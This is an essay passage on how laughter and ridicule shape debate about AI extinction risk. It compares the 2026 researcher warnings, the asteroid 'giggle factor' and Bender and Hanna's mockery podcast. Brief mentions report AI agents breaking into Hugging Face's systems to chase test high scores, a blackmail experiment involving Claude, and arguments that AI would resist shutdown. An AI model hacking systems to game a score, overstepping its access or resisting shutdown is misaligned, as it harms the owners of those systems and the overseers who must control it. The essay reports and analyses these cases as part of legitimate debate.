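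Billig distinguished disciplinary humor, which mocks people who break the rules, from rebellious humor, which mocks the rules or the people who impose them. He thought jokes that feel rebellious can still keep people in line. He used "unlaughter" to mean a conspicuous failure to laugh when others expect laughter.

On this account, the audience matters more than the target. A doctoral student who sees colleagues laugh at a question about AI takeover may decide not to ask one, even if nobody laughs at the student. Billig relied on earlier theorists, others' research and everyday examples, and did not measure how ridicule affects scientists. Discipline can also be useful, since physicists save time when students learn not to submit designs for perpetual motion machines.

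### Laughter as shorthand

A more benign explanation is that a joke saves time and shows that people share the same background knowledge. The psychologist Robert Provine and his students recorded about 1,200 instances of laughter in public places and found that most followed ordinary remarks, while fewer than one in five followed anything like a joke. People seem to laugh largely to show that they are on good terms and understand one another.

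Thomas Flamson and Clark Barrett, who study human behavior at UCLA, argued in 2008 that a joke works like an encrypted message, because only listeners with the right knowledge can get it. They reported that people with the relevant background found jokes funnier.

Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars fits this explanation well. Someone who already knows his argument about timing can recognize it from that phrase alone. A research team that calls a proposal "Skynet" may likewise be referring to an argument that everyone on the team has heard and rejected.

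A joke used as shorthand for an argument fails when it reaches people who don't know the argument. It also fails inside the group if everyone assumes that someone else has checked the argument. The laughter then signals a shared belief that good reasons exist, although nobody present could give them.

### Krueger's explanation

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment for New Scientist, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger writes that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but supposed that AI researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he had come to believe that the main reasons were cultural and historical.

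Krueger's explanation is that by 2012, after several cycles of hype had ended in disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers were often the ones who did not know the arguments.

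In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its support for AI research. For years afterward, some computer scientists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it made them sound like dreamers. A researcher who asked what would happen if AI succeeded risked sounding like the people whose promises had cost the field its funding.

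But failed predictions are also evidence. Someone who had watched human-level AI fail to arrive in 1985 had good reason to doubt that it would arrive soon, so part of what Krueger calls culture may have been a sensible response to failed predictions. Those failures are evidence about timing, however, and not about whether a very capable system would resist correction. A researcher could correctly conclude that human-level AI was not coming soon and then mistake that for an answer to what would happen if it did come.

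The plain alternative to Krueger's explanation is that researchers had assessed the claim and found it weak. Several observations would help to tell the two apart:

- **Stating the argument.** People who have assessed a claim can usually describe it in a form its defenders accept and say which premise they doubt. LeCun could do this by the end of his 2019 debate with Stuart Russell, so the plain explanation fits him better than Krueger's. Field's finding that people who knew less about instrumental convergence were more dismissive fits Krueger better, though the correlation was weak.
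- **Responding to progress.** Researchers who rejected the claim because AI was feeble should have reconsidered as it improved, even if they then found other reasons to reject it. An inherited habit would have survived the improvement without new reasons.
- **Equal treatment of hope.** Anyone who learned from failed hype should be as skeptical of AI that cures all disease as of AI that kills everyone. Emily Bender and Gary Marcus pass this test easily, since both attack the industry's promises as well.
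- **Indifference to the author.** An experimenter could give researchers the same argument under the name of a philosopher or of a leading machine-learning scientist. If the name made no difference, the idea that researchers look down on outsiders would lose support.

Krueger's article also follows the pattern that Gilbert and Mulkay found, since he attributes his colleagues' view to their history and his own to arguments. This doesn't make him wrong. But a critic could just as easily give a cultural explanation of why Krueger changed his mind, and the tests above would apply to that explanation too.

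Krueger thinks his colleagues overlook an argument about competition. He suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1 percent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. If 100 people each took that gamble independently, the chance of at least one escape would be about 63 percent. Critics would need to know this argument before they could dispute the 1 percent figure or the assumption of independence.

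### Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, who was laughing and why became a news story. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent time among London's rationalists and briefly tried commodity trading, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Gizmodo reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o, and had been at Anthropic for only months when he resigned.

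Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic had, but that its staff believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. His most quoted claim was that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before 2030. Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post.

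He also described two ways of talking, much as Mulkay and Gilbert had. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. Hindustan Times reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss privately.

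Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, also agreed, writing, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

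When the BBC asked several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, some answered "Lol" and "Haaaaaa," according to Mesazhi, an Albanian-language news site that summarized the BBC's report. They argued that claims of extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his new fear was exaggerated because he gave so little detail or proof. Colin Fraser, the Meta data scientist, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that kill people.

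Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety research company, gave a different reason. He said people in the industry were joking partly because the warnings were old, and that employees of AI companies had not suddenly realized the previous week that AI would kill everyone.

### The laughers' reasons

People outside the industry also complained about missing detail. A technology reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote that Coxon's post was vague and did not name any project that could be shut down to avoid the danger. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." Her remark is boundary-work because it places the warnings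 outside science, but it also gives a criterion that the people she criticizes could try to meet.

Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, objected to the scenario in which an AI makes a virus. He compared making a virus to building with Legos without instructions, because the temperature and the order of assembly must be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that it could use an automated laboratory.

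Larsen and Soares explain how an AI might get access to a laboratory, which doesn't answer Xing's point that the work usually fails even for people who have one. They would need to show that greater intelligence prevents most of those failures. Xing's objection covers only the biological route, but unlike the reply "Haaaaaa," it gives a specific reason that others can examine.

The idea's age is not a reason to reject it, but Jain's remark does show that a laugh need not express disbelief. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years might laugh because the public is shocked by something their colleagues discuss routinely. A journalist who takes every "Lol" as disbelief in the risk would misread that person.

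Hugging Face also joked about an attack it knew was real. Mesazhi reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, a document appeared briefly on its site telling AI agents to get their high scores elsewhere, since there was no need to hack Hugging Face.

### The employees who agreed

Zeteo listed nine researchers, including Coxon, who warned about AI risk within 72 hours. Besides Hubinger, it named Anna Wang and Drake Thomas of Anthropic, Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, and two people who had left, Geoffrey Irving and Alex Turner. Turner, who had reviewed the 2019 debate on instrumental convergence, said he stepped down from DeepMind in June over similar concerns. "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that," he wrote, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

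A few days later Bilal Chughtai, who had also recently left DeepMind, wrote that he too believed AI could kill everyone. In *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, Wu (2026) reports that Chughtai remained optimistic about developing AI safely and had joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

Neither group is a representative sample of the industry. The companies employ thousands of people, and those who feel strongly are more likely to post or to answer a reporter. Most of the people on Zeteo's list work or used to work on safety or alignment, and people who choose that work are already more worried than other researchers. Marks's statement about senior staff is easier to test than the claim that "the people building AI" share one belief, because a company could survey its employees anonymously and compare the answers by rank.

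The episode gives Billig's account only partial support. If private fear was as common as Coxon claimed, concern about sounding foolish may have kept people quiet until one of them spoke. But employers' rules, stock options and ordinary caution could also explain the silence. Kirsch wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble," which suggests he feared something worse than ridicule. Mockery did not stop others from speaking after Coxon did.

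People also mocked researchers for saying a technology may kill everyone and then continuing to build it. Zeteo asked whether creating an alignment plan wasn't Hubinger's job, and whether Thomas, who had talked of burning his equity to the ground, would still do so when Anthropic sold shares to the public. These jokes make sense only if the reader takes the warning seriously. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting," he called the word "doomer" "kind of insane," because the companies' own chief executives had made similar statements in public. He was also drawing a boundary and placing himself on the respectable side of it.

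### The giggle factor

People who warn about AI sometimes compare themselves to the scientists who warned about asteroids. For years those scientists met what they called the "giggle factor," which *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) defined as the tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings. One of them, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman, gave a detailed account in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998).

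Several astronomers had described the danger of asteroid impacts by the 1950s. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. The following year a NASA workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, concluded that a smaller impact could threaten civilization. Chapman interviewed those involved and found that the workshop's report never came out because the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished it. Some people had suspected that NASA was nervous about proposals to destroy asteroids with nuclear weapons.

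Conference organizers and journal editors were cautious too. In 1988 the organizers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison on the present-day impact hazard, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster. The journal Science later declined to send an article by the two men to reviewers, and Nature published it in 1994. Chapman never learned why Science had declined it, so he could not say whether ridicule played any part.

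Politicians were openly mocked. When Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favorite target of comedians, expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists made fun of him. He reportedly became angry at the aide who had arranged the speech. This is the kind of discipline Billig describes, because the next aide would hesitate to arrange such a speech.

Congress asked NASA for two studies in 1990. Morrison led the Spaceguard Survey, which reported in 1992 and proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, they would find 90 percent of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than a kilometer.

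The other study, on how to stop an asteroid, damaged the cause. Its meeting at Los Alamos excluded the press and prominently featured Edward Teller, the nuclear physicist who had promoted President Reagan's missile defense program. Some participants relied on a flawed analysis that exaggerated the danger from small objects, which burn up in the atmosphere. Commentators suspected that Cold War weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy and that astronomers wanted telescopes. The Wall Street Journal's headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman shared some of these doubts and asked the organizers to leave his name off the report. The laughter that followed was partly a reaction to bad arguments and evident self-interest. In 1993 NASA set aside less than $500,000 for the search.

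### What ended the laughter

In March 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered a comet heading for Jupiter, and in July 1994 its fragments struck the planet. The largest of the 21 impacts released 600 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal, according to The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon*. Don Yeomans, who headed NASA's near-Earth object program, recalled that before the impacts people would laugh and ask, "when was the last time?" Afterward, astronomers could point to a recent example that they had on film.

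The laughter did not stop at once. On March 11, 1998, astronomers announced that an asteroid about a mile wide had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028, which others took to mean more than one in a thousand. They withdrew the warning the next day. That summer *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* filled cinemas. But in 2000 the Los Angeles Times reported that NASA was spending only about $2 million a year on its asteroid search and was years behind schedule. In *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (Lyman, 2003), Stefan Michalowski of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development still called the giggle factor "the biggest barrier we have."

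Laughter about asteroid impacts faded as the surveys produced results. By about 2011 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the asteroids larger than a kilometer, and NASA's spending on the search had passed $20 million a year. In 2013 a much smaller object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. When the estimated chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032 briefly reached 3 percent, space agencies tracked the asteroid and newspapers reported the number. Further observations soon brought the estimate close to zero.

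Being able to calculate asteroid impact rates did not by itself end the laughter. Chapman writes that the estimates made at Snowmass in 1981 differed little from those astronomers had made decades earlier, so the numbers existed throughout the years of laughter. A visible event drew attention to them, and a growing catalog of asteroids gave governments something to fund. However, Chapman and Yeomans are recalling their own struggle, and nobody measured the laughter from year to year.

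The table compares the evidence in the two cases.

| Question | Asteroid impacts | AI risk claims |
|---|---|---|
| Has it happened before? | Yes; craters on Earth and the Moon record it | No takeover has happened; evidence comes from tests and lesser incidents |
| How often should people expect it? | An object a kilometer wide strikes about every 100,000 years | No rate exists; estimates rest on judgment |
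| Can anyone predict a particular case? | Usually yes, decades ahead, once astronomers know the orbit | No agreed method identifies which future system would be dangerous |
| How quickly can others correct a false alarm? | In one day in 1998 | Perhaps only when the predicted date has passed |
| What does searching achieve? | Each object on a safe orbit comes off the list | A clean test lowers the estimate only a little if a system might behave differently elsewhere |

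An impact every 100,000 years on average means a one-in-a-thousand chance per century, and two astronomers who disagree can re-examine the same craters. Chapman's figures also show how surveys reduce the risk. If a survey finds three quarters of the threatening objects and none is on course for Earth, a quarter of the original risk remains.

AI estimates have no comparable basis. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two exercises. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 forecasters and experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38 percent, about one eightieth as high. The different outcomes and dates explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that predictions vary widely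 "because we are clueless." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the judgment that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling."

Wide disagreement is a reason to distrust any single figure, including a very low one. Astronomers were able to watch a comet hit Jupiter, but Krueger points out that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone. The Hugging Face break-in came closest to a visible event in 2026, but because people regained control, it was much weaker evidence of a takeover than the comet was of an impact.

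### Asteroid scientists and fiction

The asteroid scientists also drew on science fiction. Morrison's committee took the name Spaceguard from Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which a survey of that name begins after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, argued in a 2007 article in *Social Studies of Science* that fiction also shaped how the scientists described asteroids. In her view, they relied on stories in which technology saves the world, and such stories have to end with someone firing a weapon. She thought this helped draw civilian astronomers into repeated meetings with weapons scientists, and so made weapons in space seem more respectable.

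Chapman's history supports part of this. The weapons scientists did get involved, and some brought ideas that he thought belonged in science fiction novels. But the astronomers did not simply go along with them. Carl Sagan opposed nuclear weapons in space even for deflecting asteroids, and he warned that a madman could use the technology to steer one toward Earth. Chapman wanted a better search and no standing defenses, and he thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

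Mellor's argument is about how scientists framed the threat and which remedies they considered. It does not weaken the physical evidence of impacts, such as the craters on the Moon. Someone who finds traces of fiction in AI risk claims could similarly check whether stories about one rogue machine have led people to prepare for a single dramatic escape and neglect slower losses of control.

### Who else was laughed at

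The asteroid scientists are a flattering comparison because they turned out to be right about the risk. People remember vindicated outsiders and tell their stories to students, but they forget most of those whom scientists laughed at for good reason. Sagan listed inventors who had been laughed at, then added, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown," to show that being ridiculed doesn't make someone right.

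Suppose scientists laugh at 100 claims and five are correct. If later writers retell four of the five correct ones and only four of the 95 mistaken ones, half of the retold stories will end in vindication, although 5 percent of the claims were correct. A collection of failed panics has the opposite bias and distorts judgment just as badly.

A warning from trained scientists can include a mechanism and a date and still be wrong. In *The Jupiter Effect* (1974), the astrophysicists John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann predicted that the planets' gathering on one side of the Sun in 1982 would set off a great earthquake on California's San Andreas Fault. They argued that the planets' pull on the Sun would affect solar activity, which would alter the Earth's rotation and trigger the fault. Other astronomers derided the prediction, Gribbin disowned it before the date arrived, and no such earthquake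 came.

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, claimed in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to Earth around 1500 BC and caused the plagues described in the Bible. Astronomers were right to reject this, because it contradicted what they knew about orbits. Some also threatened to boycott textbooks from the book's publisher, Macmillan, which transferred it to Doubleday while it was a best seller.

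## Ridicule as a deliberate method

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna defend ridicule as a way of answering claims about AI that they consider inflated, including AI risk claims. They mock these claims on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and call this "ridicule as praxis," where praxis means putting ideas into action. In *Beyond the Hype*, they explain that they mean having fun pointing out that "synthetic media extruding machines are janky and tacky," meaning that programs that generate text and pictures do shoddy work.

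### The case for mockery

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna recall a group chat in April 2022 about how to answer long papers and articles that exaggerated what AI could do. Margaret Mitchell, another AI researcher, suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters talk over terrible science-fiction films. A few months later, Bender came across a Google researcher's blog post that would take an hour to read. Answering every part of it in writing seemed exhausting, so she and Hanna went through it in that format on a livestream. They expected to need an hour but needed three sessions.

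They defend the method in interviews and in the book, and the defense has four parts:

1. Inflated claims about AI, frightening ones included, benefit the firms that sell it.
2. A solemn reply gives such a claim a standing it hasn't earned.
3. Laughter frees an audience from deference to experts and executives.
4. The mockery comes with close reading of the sources.

Bender and Hanna attack the habit of asking people for their p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers and executives for theirs at a forum in late 2023, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call the term "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while companies profit and AI systems harm people now. One of their examples of current harm is the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because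 a facial recognition search had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to an image of a thief. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that boosters and doomers agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will solve everyone's problems or kill everyone.

Bender and Hanna say less about why a serious reply would help the other side. Bender said she avoided written rebuttals because they were tiring. But Hanna told the editor Justin Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that AI already had "legions of celebrators," so critics need not praise it before they criticize it. They also want people to discard the p(doom) framing. Someone who answers Schumer's question with "0.1 percent" has already accepted that the question makes sense.

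Discussing deference in This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back*, they describe the method as pointing out that "the emperor wears no clothes." Bender told KQED that ridicule is one of several antidotes to hype, along with labor organizing and meeting other doubters, and that many listeners had felt alone among colleagues who loved the technology. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *AI Hell in a Handbasket* (2025), she calls such episodes cathartic for the hosts too, a chance to yell about everything that has piled up.

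The close reading has produced results. In 2023 Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, citing a 1994 letter about intelligence, signed by 52 academics, that Hanna considers racist. She told Hendrix that the lead author got in touch and that the researchers removed the citation. Bender declined to credit her and Hanna's show, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, because she had also complained on Twitter. Two years later the lead author, Sébastien Bubeck, wrote that almost all of the paper's predictions had come true. Bender and Hanna reported on the show that the paper contained no predictions.

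### The Sanders episode

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. His guests were the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, who had written about the culture of AI research for New Scientist; and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Bender and Hanna (2026) played eight clips from the event in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*. They and Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, interrupted the clips to comment. The table gives five of the clips.

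| Clip | Joke | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders says that rich people are building "a runaway train with no brakes" | Silicon Valley billionaires would never build a train | He moves from what scientists think possible to what is already happening |
| Sanders wants a treaty like those on nuclear weapons | "The whole thing is a scare something" | Nuclear weapons exist, and everyone agrees that people decide how to use them |
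| Tegmark says that the smartest species at the zoo is not the one in the cages | Did he put his son in a cage? | Domination doesn't follow from intelligence, and viruses can kill people without any |
| Krueger says that AI progress keeps exceeding expectations | He should have "citation needed" tattooed on his forehead | High scores on tests may not carry over to real work, and models may have trained on the answers |
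| Tegmark describes the blackmail experiment | The panelists have strange sexual anxieties | Claude was taking part in interactive fiction |

Other jokes came without an argument. The hosts complained that Tegmark blew into his microphone, and Hanna ended the main segment by singing, in the style of the musical *Hamilton*, as Tegmark locked in the zoo with his son. Even without the jokes, the program contains several objections to the panel's evidence and a complaint about priorities, so it would be unfair to call it mere ridicule.

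The objection about tests is the strongest. Hanna said that the coding problems in SWE-bench, on which the best score rose from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent, are a poor guide to real-world work. OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This weakens one common argument for expecting superhuman AI soon. Bender's claim that superintelligence is "never gonna happen" goes much further, and she gives no reason for "never" in the episode. The reason she gives elsewhere is that language models only learn which pieces of words go together and that readers imagine a mind behind the result. That is a good warning against trusting a chatbot's fluency, but it applies less to software that acts, since a program does not need a mind to break into a computer.

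Other objections are weaker. One is that viruses can kill people without being intelligent, but Tegmark was claiming that greater intelligence would be enough to take control. Bender also doubted the comparison with nuclear treaties because governments were making promises about their own conduct, not that of private companies. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments promise to stop private companies from making such weapons and to let inspectors into the companies' plants.

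The fast format also makes close reading harder. When Krueger said that leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called this "bullshit" and asked whether the companies even said so. The next month, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, though outsiders can't check the figure. Maréchal spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the panel's fears are "cuckoo," and neither host questioned it. But Field's survey and the larger survey that Grace co-led both show that many AI researchers see some chance of catastrophe.

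Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that her podcast with Hanna always reacts to something, whereas their book has to make a case that stands by itself. That case includes questions that anyone can ask about a system without ridiculing it, such as whether its input contains enough information to produce its output. A recording of speech contains enough to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't contain enough to show whether someone is a criminal, because crime is a social category.

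### Shaftesbury's test of truth

The English philosopher Anthony Ashley Cooper, third Earl of Shaftesbury, made a bolder claim for ridicule three centuries earlier. In 1707 Protestant refugees known as the French Prophets were falling into trances in London and announcing God's coming judgment. Some people wanted the authorities to punish them. In *A Letter Concerning Enthusiasm* (1708), Shaftesbury argued that persecution would feed their zeal, and he was pleased to hear that a puppet show at Bartholomew Fair was mocking them instead.

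Shaftesbury generalized the idea in *Sensus Communis* (1709), where he wrote that truth "may bear all lights" and that ridicule is one of them. He argued that joking will not hurt a sound belief, so people should distrust any belief whose holders forbid jokes. He also repeated a saying of the Greek orator Gorgias that a subject is suspicious if it can't bear joking, and a joke is false wit if it can't bear serious examination. People who defend mockery tend to remember only the first part of the saying.

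Shaftesbury's best example was Socrates, whose reputation he thought only grew after the playwright Aristophanes made a fool of him in *The Clouds*. But in Plato's account of the trial, Socrates blames the comedy for some of the prejudice against him. His philosophy survived, but the ridicule may have helped lead the jury to sentence him to death.

The clergyman John Brown gave the fullest reply in 1751. He argued that a skillful writer can make anything contemptible by surrounding it with false or degrading details, and that only reason can find out whether the details are true. The poet Mark Akenside had already defended Shaftesbury against a similar objection by William Warburton. Akenside held that people's sense of the ridiculous correctly judges whatever they put before it, and that if someone describes the thing falsely, the fault is in the description. An argument with a false premise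 goes wrong in the same way. This is a fair defense of laughter, but it means laughter is not a separate test, since somebody must first check the description.

Even an accurate description can mislead. When Edward Jenner began infecting people with cowpox to protect them from smallpox, a critic could truthfully say that doctors were scratching matter from a diseased cow into healthy children. In 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew Jenner's patients with small cows bursting out of their arms and faces. The picture is still funny, even though vaccination later wiped out smallpox.

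Bender and Hanna choose their descriptions with the same care. Bender told KQED that she says "extrude" because "it's a little gross." Mulvihill (2026), who reviewed the last chapter of *The AI Con* in *CBR*, writes that the two avoid words such as "hallucination" because metaphors quietly shape how people understand technology. Their own metaphors have the same effect. They object when executives describe people as machines that put out words, since this leaves out people's inner lives and relationships. "Text extruder" could likewise be accurate and still leave out something that matters to the risk argument. In the Sanders episode, Bender mentioned part of what it leaves out when she described AI agents as text machines that people have connected to other software, producing "random actions." But the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later did not act at random, since hundreds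 of them worked toward the same test result.

A laugh is evidence against a claim only if audiences laugh more often at false claims than at true ones. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and an audience laughs at 60 percent of false claims and 50 percent of true ones. After a laugh, the claim has about a 45 percent chance of being true. If a comedian is skilled enough to get a laugh out of 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, the chance stays at 50 percent, because the laughter no longer depends on whether the claim is true.

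In the Sanders episode, Krueger said that superintelligence might take five years and that he would be surprised if it took 20. The hosts and Maréchal laughed at him for hedging and at the size of his error bars. A few minutes earlier they had laughed at Jack Clark of Anthropic for giving a number at all, a 60 percent chance of AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are open to objection, but one of these two complaints could be made about any forecast.

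### Targets who are not firms

The strongest ethical defense of this mockery is that it is aimed at the powerful. That defense applies to mocking a company that advertises a product with claims it can't support, and to mocking wealthy donors, such as the effective altruists who Maréchal says are pouring money into congressional primaries. It applies less well to mocking friends. Mulvihill quotes Bender and Hanna's advice to readers to "troll the hell out of" friends who post AI-generated artwork. They may be right that the pictures are tacky, but these friends don't have the power of a company or a wealthy donor.

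Krueger and Tegmark don't fit well either. Bender compares doomers with boosters by saying that both think AI is inevitable, yet Tegmark told Sanders that he hoped society could "quite quickly" change course, and in 2023 his institute had asked for a pause. Bender noticed that Krueger seemed to hold technology companies responsible and called this part of the "insidiousness" of the message. Hanna told KQED that many people who worry about AI work in the industry, and gave as an example *AI 2027*'s lead author, who "works at OpenAI," according to a computer-generated transcript. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he published the scenario.

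Bender and Hanna could answer that motives don't matter. If a frightening claim makes a product sound powerful, it may attract investors even when the speaker wants the company shut down. That is possible, but Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that investors behave this way, and LeCun, a critic of these warnings, called them terrible marketing. The reply also removes the ethical justification for ridicule, because a researcher who resigns to warn the public, as Coxon did, has less power than the company he criticizes. Ridiculing such a person needs another defense, such as that the claim is false, which the critic then has to show.

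### Whether a solemn reply lends standing

The biologist Richard Dawkins refuses to debate creationists, on the advice of his colleague Stephen Jay Gould, because he believes that sharing a stage with a scientist makes them look respectable. The people Bender and Hanna mock may reason the same way. Bender told Hendrix that most of them either didn't know about the show or "didn't want to draw attention to us."

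In six online experiments reported in 2019 by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, people heard someone argue against established science, usually about vaccines. The speaker did the most damage to the audience's attitudes when nobody replied. Replies that corrected the facts or exposed the speaker's misleading techniques reduced the damage. The experiments compared replies with silence, not serious replies with funny ones, so they don't show that mockery is worse. They do suggest that answering a bad argument seriously usually does more good than harm.

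The premise also assumes that critics can deny people standing by refusing to debate them. Creationists gain standing from a debate with a famous biologist, but Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Sanders has a seat in the Senate, and neither needs a linguist's reply to get a hearing. An hour of jokes also draws attention to their claims, as a debate would.

A better reason to joke is to counter deference. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked but keeps quiet for fear of looking stupid. Anyone who tries a chatbot can see it make things up, and a joke may give a nervous employee the courage to say so. But the child in the story doesn't joke. He states a fact that the others can confirm by looking, which isn't possible with a system that doesn't exist yet. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* advertises an explanation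 of "why ridicule works to keep big tech's claims in check," but Hanna told Hendrix that educating policymakers had been "really awful." Hanna said educating the public had been "very fruitful," judging by comments from grateful readers, but people who send such comments probably agreed to begin with.

### Price's low bar

Even accurate mockery can be a mistake if the possible harm is large enough. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wants the title to become a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation."

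Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack can be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because punishing an innocent person is worse. In each case, the side whose error would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof. Price concludes that when the possible error is overlooking human extinction, the people who want to set the risk aside must meet the higher standard.

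His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. The night before the January 1986 launch, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. Mulloy's question was an appeal to ridicule because it made waiting for warmer weather sound like waiting indefinitely. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

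Price applies the principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Its editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. They called the warnings "fearmongering narratives," compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, and said they benefited technology firms. Bender and Hanna make the same argument about firms, but with jokes. Price does not claim that Russell and the other worried scientists are right, but he replies that the editors had no body of expertise to match theirs and that dismissing them so confidently was "little short of reckless."

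His argument is strong against the instruction to stop talking, but weaker against a critic who says that extinction is improbable and leaves others free to study it. The principle concerns what people can safely ignore and does not make any claim more probable. The editors also had a point that working on one danger takes attention away from others. Price accepts this but thinks that the same community should study both kinds of risk. He is not neutral, since he was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

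Price suggests commercial flying as a rough guide to how safe AI should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. For a danger that could kill eight billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance still means 800 expected deaths. But he doesn't say what in AI corresponds to a flight. A limit of 1 in 10 million for each new model would allow far more total risk than the same limit for the whole history of AI.

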